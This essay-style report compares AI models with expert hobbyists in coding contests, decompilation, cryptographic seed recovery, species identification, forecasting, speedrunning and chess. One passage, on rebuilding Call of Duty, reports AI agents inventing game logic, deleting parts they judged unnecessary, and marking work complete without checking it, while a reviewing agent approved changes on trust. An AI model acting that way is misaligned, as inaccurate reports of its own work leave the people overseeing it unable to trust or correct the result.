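At the next World Tour Finals, the organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people and gave contestants two days to work on it. OpenAI's system still won easily. In Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), Dębiak said that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to predict. Unlike the 9.5% margin of 2025, his estimate does not depend on how one problem awards points.

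The rules also made it hard to win by tuning a program to the visible tests. According to AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, the rankings shown during the contest were provisional, and the organisers decided the final ranking with new inputs.

The algorithm final took place the next day and lasted seven hours. OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored the maximum 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human finalists, who competes as tour1st, scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

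The hardest problems for people were not always the hardest for the system. The system solved A, B and C in under an hour but needed about three hours for D and longer still for E. No human solved C or E, so tour1st's 4,300 points must have come from A and B, worth 900 points each, and D, worth 2,500. This does not prove that the human finalists found C harder than D, because they may have put less effort into C, which was worth only 1,500 points.

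The system worked on D and E for a long time, failing repeatedly but continuing until it succeeded. Borys Minaiev, a former world champion at the ICPC university contest who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that the system had usually solved everything in earlier contests within an hour. Dębiak observed that AI had previously found a solution either quickly or not at all.

Minaiev described the entry as a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release, with a small harness that let it use more computing during the contest. The entry had no internet access. It was much closer to a general-purpose model than ALE-Agent was, although a customer who sends GPT-5.6 a single request would not get the same performance. There is no figure for the computing it used, so its cost can't be compared with the $1,300 that Sakana AI spent.

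| Contest | AI's place | Known about the AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 047, May 2025 | 21st of about 1,000 | Gemini 2.5 Pro in a harness built for these contests |
| World Tour Finals, heuristic, July 2025 | 2nd, behind Dębiak | OpenAI model comparable to o3, reportedly adapted |
| AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 1st, ahead of 804 people | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro in a harness built for these contests |
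| World Tour Finals, heuristic, 2026 | 1st | OpenAI system |
| World Tour Finals, algorithm, 2026 | 1st, ahead of 12 finalists | OpenAI model comparable to GPT-5.6 in a small harness |

OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each competition, but others have openly done this. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system built for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. At the 2026 olympiad, under the same limits on time, submissions and internet access as the contestants, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best student scored 498.27.

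In the same project, a smaller model gained slightly more points from its harness than from its special training. It scored 130 on the 2025 olympiad before that training and 291 afterwards. The harness, which generated, tested and corrected many solutions, raised this to 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

### Rebuilding a game from the finished program

A contest lasts hours or days, and its organisers choose the problem and how to judge the answer. Many technical hobbyists instead spend years on projects with no opponent or deadline. They have to decide what to work on next, notice when they have gone wrong, and work out how to tell when they have finished.

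One such hobby is decompiling video games. Programmers write a game as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler turns it into machine code. The compiler usually discards the names and comments that explained what each part was for. Decompiling the game means working out source code from the machine code. Some players do this to find glitches that help them finish a game faster, while others want to modify the game, run it on a new device, or preserve code that might otherwise disappear.

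Matching decompilation sets a stricter standard. The new source code must produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte, when compiled with the original compiler and settings, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*. Code that behaves correctly may still fail, because changing the order of two calculations, for example, may not affect the result but can lead the compiler to arrange its instructions differently. Volunteers have often spent hours adjusting a single function, a small section of code that does one job, and a moderately large game could take a team years.

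Matching the original program byte for byte is tedious for people but convenient for AI agents, because a computer can check the result automatically. An agent can write a version of a function, compile it, see where the bytes differ and try again for hours without anyone grading its work. Automatic checking also makes such tasks well suited to training AI. Identical bytes prove that the new program will behave like the old one, but its source code can still be full of unhelpful names.

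An amateur project from 2026 shows what can happen without such a check. Over three months, Maurice Heumann and several collaborators had AI agents rebuild an old first-person shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, from 2009. (A token is a word or part of a word that a model reads or writes.) Heumann's *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (2026) describes starting with three agents that wrote code and a fourth that reviewed it. The team used general-purpose Claude and OpenAI models with ordinary subscriptions.

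After a month, the agents had worked through about 80% of the game. It started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the game's logic and removed other parts as unnecessary. They had also replaced simple reads from memory with searches that were orders of magnitude slower. The reviewing agent let many of these changes through because it relied on the other agents' comments justifying them instead of comparing the code with the original.

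Heumann blames this on the lack of an objective definition of "correct". His team then set out to build an automatic pass-or-fail check that the agents could use on each function. By the time of the Tom's Hardware report, 83% of the game's functions matched the original byte for byte.

The agents also had trouble staying on task. They moved on before finishing a function, stopped working to wait for test results that would have reached them anyway, and marked work as complete without checking it thoroughly. The team wrote a document of instructions and had the agents reread it every hour, which worked well for the rest of the project. A four-hour contest would not have shown how much this supervision mattered. The project is strong evidence that people with AI agents can do work that once took a team of volunteers years, but much weaker evidence that a model could do it alone.

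### The closing of decomp.dev

By October 2026, AI had changed the hobby enough that some people no longer enjoyed it. Decomp.dev, a website created in 2024, tracked how much of each game volunteers had finished in matching decompilation projects. On 15 October its administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was shutting down. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* specifies that the announcement concerned the site's public index of projects.

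Encounter's complaint was mainly about how people were using AI. In *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), Encounter describes "hostile forks", in which someone copies a project that volunteers have worked on, has AI finish it, and contributes little or nothing back. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. The progress bars had motivated people when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but now they encouraged users to spend tokens just to raise the number.

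Koebler writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra have made decompiling a game trivially easy. Encounter is more cautious, saying that AI can greatly speed up the work "with the right guidance, human input, and code reviews". According to TechSpot, volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of the games in the news, including *GoldenEye 007* and *Super Smash Bros. Melee*. AI was mostly finishing the last part, where such projects used to stall. Better tools for reading machine code and comparing programs also helped.

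In many of these projects, the AI started from the humans' work and people guided it, so the projects can't provide a score for AI against a human team. They do show that AI has taken over much of the labour in a hobby that used to require rare skill and patience. Few contest results could show this, because even if a model won every contest on a site, the contestants would have just as much reason to compete with one another.

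### The mystery of the elliptic-curve seeds

People who decompile a program can check their work against the original, but some amateur investigators don't know what kind of answer to look for. One group spent years trying to find the origin of a few numbers in a US cryptography standard.

The standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2000, helps computers verify that a website or a piece of software is genuine. Its security depends on curves, and the best-known ones have the form

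y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means that only the remainder after dividing by p counts. As Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, explains, nearly every value of b should give a secure curve, but someone might be able to engineer a weak one. The standard therefore computes b from another number, called a seed, using a hash function that scrambles it unpredictably. Nobody can choose b and work back to a suitable seed.

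But someone could try many seeds and keep one that gave a weak curve. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from. People had reason to be suspicious, since the agency had put a backdoor into another standard.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee credited with generating the seeds, recalled hashing a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes him as saying it was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words, and he died in early 2023. In October 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a $12,288 bounty for the answer, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. Searchers, including some Anthropic employees, tried to reconstruct the joke and failed.

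In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude. According to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, the employee did not mention the joke. In under 30 minutes, the model found that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the time on a computer's clock.

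*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) summarises Anthropic's account of how the model did this. The model guessed that the NSA's program used a random number generator from a standard 1990s programming library. It then wrote a program to test whether pieces of each seed looked like successive outputs of such a generator. In some of the seeds, every 32-bit piece began with a zero. This had only a 1 in 5,810 chance of happening by accident, but it is what a generator called lrand48 would produce, because its outputs are only 31 bits long.

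Generators in this family keep a 48-bit number, called the state, and update it with a simple rule:

next state = (a × state + c) mod 2^48

where a and c are fixed numbers. Each output reveals only part of the state. For the seeds of the curves in the formula above, the program had kept even fewer bits of each output, so the model used a mathematical technique called lattice reduction to recover the missing part. Every state has exactly one predecessor, so the model could then run the rule backwards until it reached a state with the pattern that the generator has when it starts from a clock time. All ten seeds of this type, five from NIST and five from a related standard, led back to times between May 1997 and April 1998.

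The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate the program tried in a run that began at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because the seed is 160 bits long and the generator has only 2^48 possible states. The chance that any of those states would reproduce an unrelated seed is about 1 in 2^112.

Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reports that he wrote his own version of the algorithm to verify the result. He also calculated that even if the NSA had been free to choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates in each run, it would have had only about a billion options. The best-known proposal for hiding a weakness in the seeds required about a trillion times as many. The Anthropic team gave the bounty to the non-profit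 behind Let's Encrypt, which meant a donation of $36,864.

Cook considers the search largely brute force, with some cleverness in choosing what to try. The hard part was coming up with the right hypothesis. Once someone suspects the right generator, a computer can test every second of 1997 and 1998, but people had owned fast enough computers for years and had used them on variations of a joke. Contest organisers usually spare contestants much of the work of finding a hypothesis by stating the problem precisely.

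The comparison with the human searchers is not matched, because they had Solinas's first-hand recollection, which turned out to be false, and the employee's question left it out. The model may still have come across the story, which was on the open web, in which case it deserves credit for looking elsewhere. If it had not, not having the false lead may have helped it. Giving the same model the question with Solinas's recollection included would help settle this.

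A project like this also lacks a public record of failures, which a contest's final standings provide. A company that tries a model on fifty old mysteries and solves one has little reason to publicise the other forty-nine. The result shows that a general-purpose model can solve a problem that dedicated amateurs had failed to solve, but not how often it would.

Part of this mystery remains unsolved. The NSA's program skipped about half of the seeds that would have given valid curves, including the 876th candidate in the P-256 run. Valsorda suggests a bug may have caused this, but none of the explanations he and others have tried fits well.

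## How does AI compare with amateur naturalists, forecasters and video-game players?

Contest programmers and AI models can both run a program to find out whether it works. Amateur naturalists, forecasters and video-game players often get no such check, or get it late. A naturalist may have only a blurred photograph of a bird that has since flown away, a forecaster may wait months for an election, and a player's wrong turn early in a game may not matter until hours later. General-purpose models have had more trouble with these pursuits than with contest programming, but few of the tests compare models with top hobbyists, and several used models that are now out of date.

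### Naming a species from a photograph

On iNaturalist, a website for recording wildlife, people upload photographs and help one another identify what is in them. A record can become "research grade" once at least two thirds of the people identifying it agree on the species. Many of these people are amateurs, and researchers test AI by comparing its answers with the identifications they agreed on.

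For *RealBirdID*, Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026) collected 31,885 such photographs of 3,442 bird species from around the world. They asked models to name the species and also checked whether the models got the genus, a group of closely related species, right.

| | Right species, % | Right genus, % |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP (specialist system) | 17.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 52.8 |
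| GPT-5 | 10.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7 | 40.6 |

BioCLIP, a model built to recognise living things, chose from a list of 3,651 names, while the general-purpose models answered an open question. That difference may explain some of BioCLIP's lead.

These very low scores come from a test that is harder than ordinary birdwatching. The researchers started with photographs that iNaturalist users could not identify beyond the genus, then gathered clear examples of every species in those genera, so most of the birds in the test have relatives that look very similar. The models also weren't told where each photograph was taken, which a birdwatcher almost always knows. When the researchers ruled out species unlikely to live at the location, the models' average score on a measure that rewards both correctness and specificity rose from 57.2 to 88.1. Part of that gain came from the location alone,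 which was usually enough to identify the genus.

*Is conservation AI ready?* (Paez Salamanca, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 10,000 iNaturalist photographs of vertebrate species that live in Colombia and, unlike in the first test, told the model that each animal had been seen in that country. The model named the exact species in 948 photographs (9.5%). It did best on reptiles (18.9%) and mammals (17.2%), and much worse on birds (4.5%), fishes (4.0%) and amphibians (2.6%).

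Someone photographing animals in Colombia would probably get better results than this, because the sample favoured obscure species. Within each order of animals, every genus had the same chance of selection, however rarely its species were photographed. Accuracy was low for species with few photographs on iNaturalist and rose mainly for those with hundreds or thousands. It also tended to be lower for recently described species, partly because older photo labels and field guides still use the previous names. Claude and Gemini models showed the same general pattern.

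Some of the errors were ones no experienced naturalist would make. In a typical family of fishes, about 19% of GPT-5.2's wrong answers named an animal that was not a fish. The model had to guess because it was required to name a species every time, but it could also rate its confidence. It chose medium confidence for 84% of the photographs, although fewer than one in ten of its answers were right.

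Photographs from automatic cameras in the forest can be harder still, because they often show an animal at night, at an odd angle or half hidden. Paez Salamanca describes one such picture of a small mammal from northern Colombia. ChatGPT was told the country and several of the animal's features, and suggested a relative of the raccoon. This was a plausible visual match, but that animal lives between southern Mexico and Panama, not in Colombia. An expert identified the mammal as an opossum.

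### Knowing when a photograph is not enough

Experienced identifiers also recognize when a photograph isn't enough to identify a species. Some birds are easy to tell apart by their songs but nearly impossible to distinguish in a picture. Lawrence and colleagues therefore included 3,253 photographs that iNaturalist users had discussed without settling on a species. The best response to these is to decline to name a species and explain what is missing, such as a clearer view or a recording of the bird's call.

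None of the models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, was much better than chance at separating the unidentifiable bird photographs from the identifiable ones. The researchers studied the written answers of four smaller open-weight models more closely. When asked just to name the bird, these models usually named one. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average refusal rate on the unidentifiable photographs from 15% to 67%, but small changes in wording could also shift the rate a lot. When the models did decline, their answers tended to cite image quality and almost never mentioned needing to hear the bird.

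### How good are the people?

Neither study had people identify the photographs under test conditions. Because the answer key consists of identifications that iNaturalist users agreed on, those users would collectively score 100% by definition. They could also look up the location and date, consult each other and take as long as they liked. The models fall far short of what this community can do together, but an individual member would too, because hardly anyone can recognise 3,442 bird species from around the world. An expert on the birds of one region might easily beat GPT-5 there but lose to it on another continent.

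Plant identification allows a more direct comparison with expert botanists, though not for general-purpose models. *Evaluating species identification apps as a tool for small plot-based surveys* tested two specialist apps on wild plants in Alberta, Canada. Flora Incognita named 79.2% correctly and iNaturalist's app 66.5%. Both scores were below the accuracy range an earlier study found for experts. Grasses and similar plants were the most difficult for Flora Incognita.

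If specialist apps trail experts on local plants, and a specialist system beats general-purpose models on birds, then general-purpose models probably trail experts at identifying local wildlife. This inference is uncertain because the two studies cover different organisms and the general-purpose models date from 2025. It would be easy to test by giving a current model and several experienced identifiers the same local photographs, labelled with place and date.

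### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters estimate the probability of future events, such as whether a government will fall by the end of the year. Their usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces to a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a forecast of 70%:

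- If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not happen, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The squaring makes honesty the best policy. If the true probability of an event is q and a forecaster says p, the score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when p equals q. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect to score 0.21, while one who says 90% can expect 0.25.

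An average Brier score depends on both calibration and the ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 30% of the events in a set of questions happen. Someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21, because their answers don't distinguish between the events. Someone else might rank the events well but put every probability too close to 0% or 100%, and end up with the same score. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the average into parts for these two skills and for the unpredictability of the questions.

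### Forecasting tournaments

Questions about the future avoid a problem with most tests of AI, which is that a model may have seen the answers in its training data. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, puts these questions to models, members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists the scores from 2024. The last column of the table below shows how sure a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have to be on every question to earn each score.

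| | Average Brier score | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.096 | 89% |
| General public | 0.121 | 86% |
| Best model, shown a crowd's forecast | 0.122 | 86% |
| Best model, not shown a crowd's forecast | 0.136 | 84% |

The best model matched the public only when it was given a human crowd's predictions. The public are casual forecasters, so this is weak evidence of how AI compares with strong amateurs. The superforecasters are a better stand-in for top hobbyists, and they did much better than every model.

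Another result from 2024 seems to favour the models, but it covers too few questions to show much. According to *Foresight Arena*, the combined forecasts of 12 models on 31 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus were statistically indistinguishable from people's. If a forecaster is 86% sure of every answer, being wrong once more raises their average error score over 31 questions by 0.023, nearly the whole gap between superforecasters and the public. The models and the people faced the same questions, which cancels some of this luck but not all of it. Combining 12 models is also a kind of harness, since averaging tends to cancel their individual errors.

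Metaculus has also run tournaments between professional forecasters and bots, which are programs that use AI models to submit forecasts automatically. It titled its report on the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots", according to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026). A bot's result depends on its harness as well as its model.

These results show that the best human forecasters were ahead of AI in 2024 and early 2025. They are poor evidence about late 2026, because developers have since replaced all the leading models from that earlier period with much stronger ones.

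Forecasting tests are slow to evaluate new models because nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known. By then, the model may be obsolete. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) avoids the wait by testing models on events in simulated worlds, where the outcomes are available immediately. But skill in a simulation may not carry over to real elections or wars.

Metaculus tries to keep its rankings current with a leaderboard called FutureEval. It compares forecasters' scores head to head and fits a single skill number to each model, similar to a player's Elo rating. The fitting method, ridge regression, pulls these numbers towards zero when there is little data. This helps prevent a lucky start from inflating a model's rating, but it may underrate a strong new model until more of its questions have resolved.

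### Racing through a video game

Some of the most dedicated video-game hobbyists are speedrunners, who compete to finish a game, or a section of it, as fast as possible. They may practise one route for years and sometimes discover tricks that the game's designers never intended. Other players check the record runs, so researchers have a reliable measure of the best human performance.

*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) compared models with these records in nine games. One task was to earn the first badge in *Pokémon Blue*, a 1990s role-playing game. This involves 13 milestones, including choosing a Pokémon, running an errand and beating a gym leader. The models saw the screen and chose the next action or short series of actions. The researchers measured time in frames, and the Game Boy shows about 60 frames a second.

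| | Frames to first badge | Game time, minutes | Multiple of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 | 11.8 |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model, got stuck much earlier. The game advances only when the model acts, so its thinking time does not count. The record holder had to play in real time, which makes the gap even more impressive. But an ordinary player on a first attempt would also be far slower than the record, so these figures do not show that the models are worse than casual players.

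Models have nevertheless improved quickly at Pokémon. In 2025, people were impressed when Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* at all. Its first completed run took about 813 hours and its second 406.5, according to Google's technical report. *PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that did well in a small part of the game. It won an average of 80.8% of 50 battles against wild Pokémon, 6% below an experienced player. These battles are short, and most of the information a player needs is on the screen, but reaching the first badge takes thousands of actions, and the player has to remember their goal and where they have been.

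### How much does the harness supply?

Speedrunners improve a route by trying a change, timing it and keeping it if it helps. Fujinuma and colleagues let models do something similar. A model wrote out every button press for a whole run in advance, submitted the list and received a report of how far the run got and how long it took. It could do this up to 200 times.

The models were surprisingly bad at improving a run that already worked. In SuperTux, an open-source game similar to *Super Mario Bros.*, seven models started from a slow run of 9,498 frames. After 200 attempts, none had cut it by more than 12%. Most did far better with no example. GLM 5.3 finished in 2,087 frames when it started from scratch, but in 8,412 when it started from the slow run. The example evidently led the models to make small improvements to a bad route when they should have abandoned it.

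The researchers then let the models test up to 200 versions of a run before each submission. With these tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut the same slow run to 1,847 frames, compared with 9,428 before. This was within 7% of the human record, or about two seconds slower. On the first level of *Super Mario Land*, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after about 220,000 test runs over 114 hours.

The models had not changed, so the difference came from the harness. Many quick, reliable checks made up for poor judgement about which changes to try, as they did for ALE-Agent in AtCoder's contests. This approach worked on levels that last less than a minute, but a longer game has far more possible sequences of button presses, and each test takes longer.

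GPT-5.6 Sol cut three frames from a 2003 run through the whole of *Super Mario Bros.* that a hobbyist had planned frame by frame with software tools, but hobbyists have since published better runs. Across all the tests without the extra checks, no model matched a human record, and the best model took on average more than twice as long as the record holders.

In NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, a harness can help a model considerably without bringing it close to winning. According to *PRO-LONG* (2026), winning requires descending more than 50 levels, which often takes tens of thousands of actions. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested GPT-5 with two sets of controls. When GPT-5 chose each basic action itself, it reached an average level of 1.5 and scored 1.78% on a measure of progress through the game. With ready-made routines that carried out several actions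 at once, it reached level 5.7 and scored 4.64%. The routines also cut the cost of a game from about $50 to $6. Experienced players do win NetHack, so even the higher score is far below what they can achieve, though GPT-5 is more than a year old.

GameWorld, a broader test, compared models with people on 170 tasks in 34 games. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that a novice completed 55.3% of the tasks and an expert 77.1%. Every model scored below both, even though the game paused while the models were thinking. The models often made progress towards a goal without reaching it. With only one novice and one expert, the exact size of the gap means little.

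### The Wikipedia game

In the Wikipedia game, a player starts on one article and has to reach another by clicking only on links. The game doesn't require quick reactions, and the models were trained on nearly all of Wikipedia, so it tests whether they can plan a route through subjects covered in their training.

*Can Language Models Play the Wikipedia Game?* (Hickey, Knight and Bishop, 2026) found that people and the best models reached the target article about equally often, but people needed fewer clicks. The study tested old models, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o succeeded in 71% of its games, but its successful routes averaged about 22 steps longer than the shortest possible route.

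One game went from "Magic star", a kind of number puzzle, to the choir of St George's Chapel at Windsor Castle. GPT-4o sensibly jumped to "Religion" on its second move, then narrowed its search through religious music and choirs. At the eighth article it missed a direct link to the target, and it took ten steps when five would have been enough.

The researchers also looked at how the wasted steps were distributed. Suppose a player has to find n key links in turn, and each click has a probability p of being the next one they need. The chance of wasting exactly x clicks is then

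C(x + n − 1, x) · pⁿ · (1 − p)^x

where C(x + n − 1, x) is the number of ways to arrange the wasted clicks among the useful ones. The models' games fitted this formula best when n was about 1, as if they wandered until they happened on a single crucial link. For people, n was about 3, which suggests that they worked through the route in stages.

The human players were not experts. Nine people of unstated skill played 109 games between them and reported their own results. They had a ten-minute limit, while the models could take up to 100 steps. The time limit probably removed some long, inefficient human games from the average. The researchers repeated their analysis without relying on the longest games, and the difference in pattern remained.

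Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with newer models in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark*. On puzzles from a daily online version of the game, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 always reached the target, while the public succeeded 98.5% of the time and wasted at least one more step on average than any model. The players were again casual, and Hickey and colleagues attribute the different result to these puzzles being easy.

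The models also had help from software that showed them at most 50 links from each page, keeping those closest to the target when a page had more. People saw every link. The help made little difference for most models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on medium-difficulty games fell from 53% to 33% when the software picked nearly all of the links at random.

No humans played the harder games, which required at least seven clicks. The best model, Gemini 3.1, solved only 29% of them within the limit of 30 clicks. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 86% of its hard games and solved only a tenth of those, but it solved every hard game in which it did not revisit a page. The models often detected that they were going in circles but kept choosing the same links. They had similar trouble keeping track of where they had been in Street View. Hickey and colleagues' software prevented such loops by removing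 pages the model had already visited, which accounts for part of GPT-4o's success at reaching its targets.

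## Does a general-purpose model match a system built for one game?

Machines beat the best human chess players decades before a general-purpose model could reliably play a full game without breaking the rules. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026) recounts that Deep Blue took a game from the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and beat him in a match the next year. Stockfish, a chess program that has run on home computers since 2008, was beating some of the top grandmasters by 2014. The Spectator's *llm chess* likens a game between ChatGPT and Stockfish to watching "a floundering lion fight a shark". Early versions of ChatGPT made elementary blunders and illegal moves.

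The fact that a machine can beat people at a game doesn't mean a general-purpose model can, and a general-purpose model that beats nearly everyone may still lose to a specialist system. Specialist systems remain far ahead at chess. General-purpose models have roughly caught up with them at geolocation and have overtaken some of them in programming contests.

### How PIGEON locates a scene

The best-known specialist GeoGuessr system is PIGEON (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023). It treats geolocation as a choice among areas of the map, called geocells. The researchers drew these cells along national and regional borders, because road markings and signs often change there. They merged areas with few training pictures and split those with many.

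In an ordinary classification task, only the correct answer earns credit, so a guess in the neighbouring cell would count as no better than one on another continent. PIGEON's training gives partial credit for near misses. For each cell, the target is

target = e^(−(D − D₀)/75)

where D is the distance in kilometres from the true location to the centre of that cell, and D₀ is the distance to the centre of the correct cell. The correct cell has a target of 1. A cell whose centre is 75 km further away has a target of 0.37, and one 300 km further away has a target of 0.02.

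PIGEON processes pictures with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and their captions. Haas and colleagues trained CLIP further on 100,000 random GeoGuessr locations, using four pictures of each, facing different directions. They generated captions from facts about each place, such as its climate, the month of the photograph and the side of the road people drive on.

For each new scene, the system picks the five most likely cells and compares the scene with the training locations inside them. It guesses the location of the best match, so it can only guess places in its training data.

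On 5,000 new locations, PIGEON named the right country 92% of the time, with a median error of 44 km. The researchers removed parts of the system one after another to find out which mattered (an ablation). The version in each row of the table also lacks everything removed in the rows above it. The table omits three changes that made little difference.

| Version of PIGEON | Right country, % | Median error, km | Average points |
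|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 92.0 | 44 | 4,525 |
| Without comparing the scene with training locations | 91.1 | 50 | 4,522 |
| Without the captions | 89.4 | 56 | 4,464 |
| Without cells that follow borders | 88.0 | 61 | 4,454 |
| With one picture instead of four | 74.7 | 131 | 3,986 |
| Without credit for near misses | 72.1 | 148 | 3,890 |

Seeing four pictures instead of one helped most. With four pictures, the more elaborate parts raised country accuracy by only about four percentage points, although they also cut the median error by about a quarter.

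Haas and colleagues then had PIGEON play 458 GeoGuessr matches in a blind experiment. Its typical error was smaller than that of players at every level, including the Champion Division, the top 0.01%. It also won all six games against one of the world's leading professionals. This is good evidence that PIGEON was better than this opponent, but not that it was much better. Its chance of winning all six would have been 1 in 64 if the two were equally good, and about 1 in 20 if it had a 61% chance of winning each game.

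### Have general-purpose models caught up with it?

Talreja and colleagues write that vision-language models with no extra training for geolocation "appear to roughly match" purpose-built methods. This is their reading of the field, which they did not test directly. They also doubt the claim that PIGEON outperforms the best players, because two of the three experts in GeoRC named the right country more often than any model tested. But PIGEON was not among those models, so their results do not refute the claim.

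In GeoRC, the general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country 91.2% of the time from a single picture, almost the same as PIGEON with four pictures. A simplified version of PIGEON that saw one picture was right 74.7% of the time. The locations were different and may not have been equally hard, but a gap of more than 16 percentage points suggests that Gemini gets more out of a single picture.

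Haas and colleagues had to train a second system, PIGEOTTO, for ordinary photographs, using about 4.5 million pictures from Flickr and Wikipedia. Its median error on three collections of Flickr photographs ranged from 147 to 383 km. In 2026, Anthropic's best model had a median error of 37 km on a different set of Flickr photographs. Comparisons on the older collections are risky. According to *Pinpoint* (2026), two of them have been public since 2017 and are probably in the training data of CLIP and large general-purpose models.

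A specialist can also fail when its task changes slightly. In *GeoAgent*, Geo-R1, a small model trained for geolocation, was competitive with general-purpose models when it was given a fixed set of pictures. When it had to use tools to explore the scene, 87.1% of its turns contained an invalid command, and its average error rose from 2,154 km with eight fixed pictures to 2,549 km. It was the only model tested that did worse when allowed to explore.

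The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to tell apart. PIGEON started from CLIP, and newer purpose-built systems rely on much more capable general-purpose models. *GeoMetric* (2026) is built on an open model that handles text and images, and it lists competing systems that call GPT-4V or Qwen3-VL-Plus. A high score from such a system partly reflects the ability of the general-purpose model inside it.

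### How well do general-purpose models play chess?

chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* is a public list that includes models from as recently as November 2026. It estimates how they would rank on Lichess, a popular chess website. chessbenchllm gives each model the position and the list of moves so far as text. The models play one another and chess programs whose Lichess ratings are known. A model that attempts an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game.

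| | Lichess rating | 95% interval | Games | Moves legal at first try, % | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | 2,243 | 2,038 to 2,449 | 13 | 99.8 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | 2,178 | 1,973 to 2,384 | 18 | 99.7 | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | 1,996 | 1,895 to 2,096 | 61 | 99.5 | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high effort) | 1,867 | 1,637 to 2,098 | 11 | 98.2 | about $2.09 |
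| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | 1,587 | 1,416 to 1,758 | 23 | 98.7 | at least $1.20 |
| o3 | 1,334 | 1,079 to 1,589 | 27 | 99.2 | $1.63 |
| GPT-4o | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5 | $0.01 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to roughly 2,130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which would make it a very strong club player. GPT-6 Astra, estimated at about 1,760, and Claude Fable 5.2, estimated at about 1,650, are closer to ordinary club strength. A grandmaster must reach 2,500, and against a player with that rating Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 11 points in 100 games.

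These estimates are rough, since most leading models have played few games. They may also be too high, because the list's creator expects people to be better than chess programs at finding and exploiting a model's systematic weaknesses.

Illegal moves are now rare but have not disappeared. Gemini 4 Carbon attempts one about every 500 moves. Claude Fable 5.2 attempts them often enough that about half of its 40-move games would include at least one. GPT-4o, from 2024, broke the rules so often that it rates below a program that picks legal moves at random, whose rating is fixed at 400 on the list.

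AI models have also improved rapidly on Kaggle Game Arena, a platform where they play games against one another. According to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, o3 won the platform's first chess exhibition in August 2025 with an estimated human rating of 1,686. The models could use no tools and had no help avoiding illegal moves. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the updated leaderboard in February 2026, far ahead of the previous Gemini generation.

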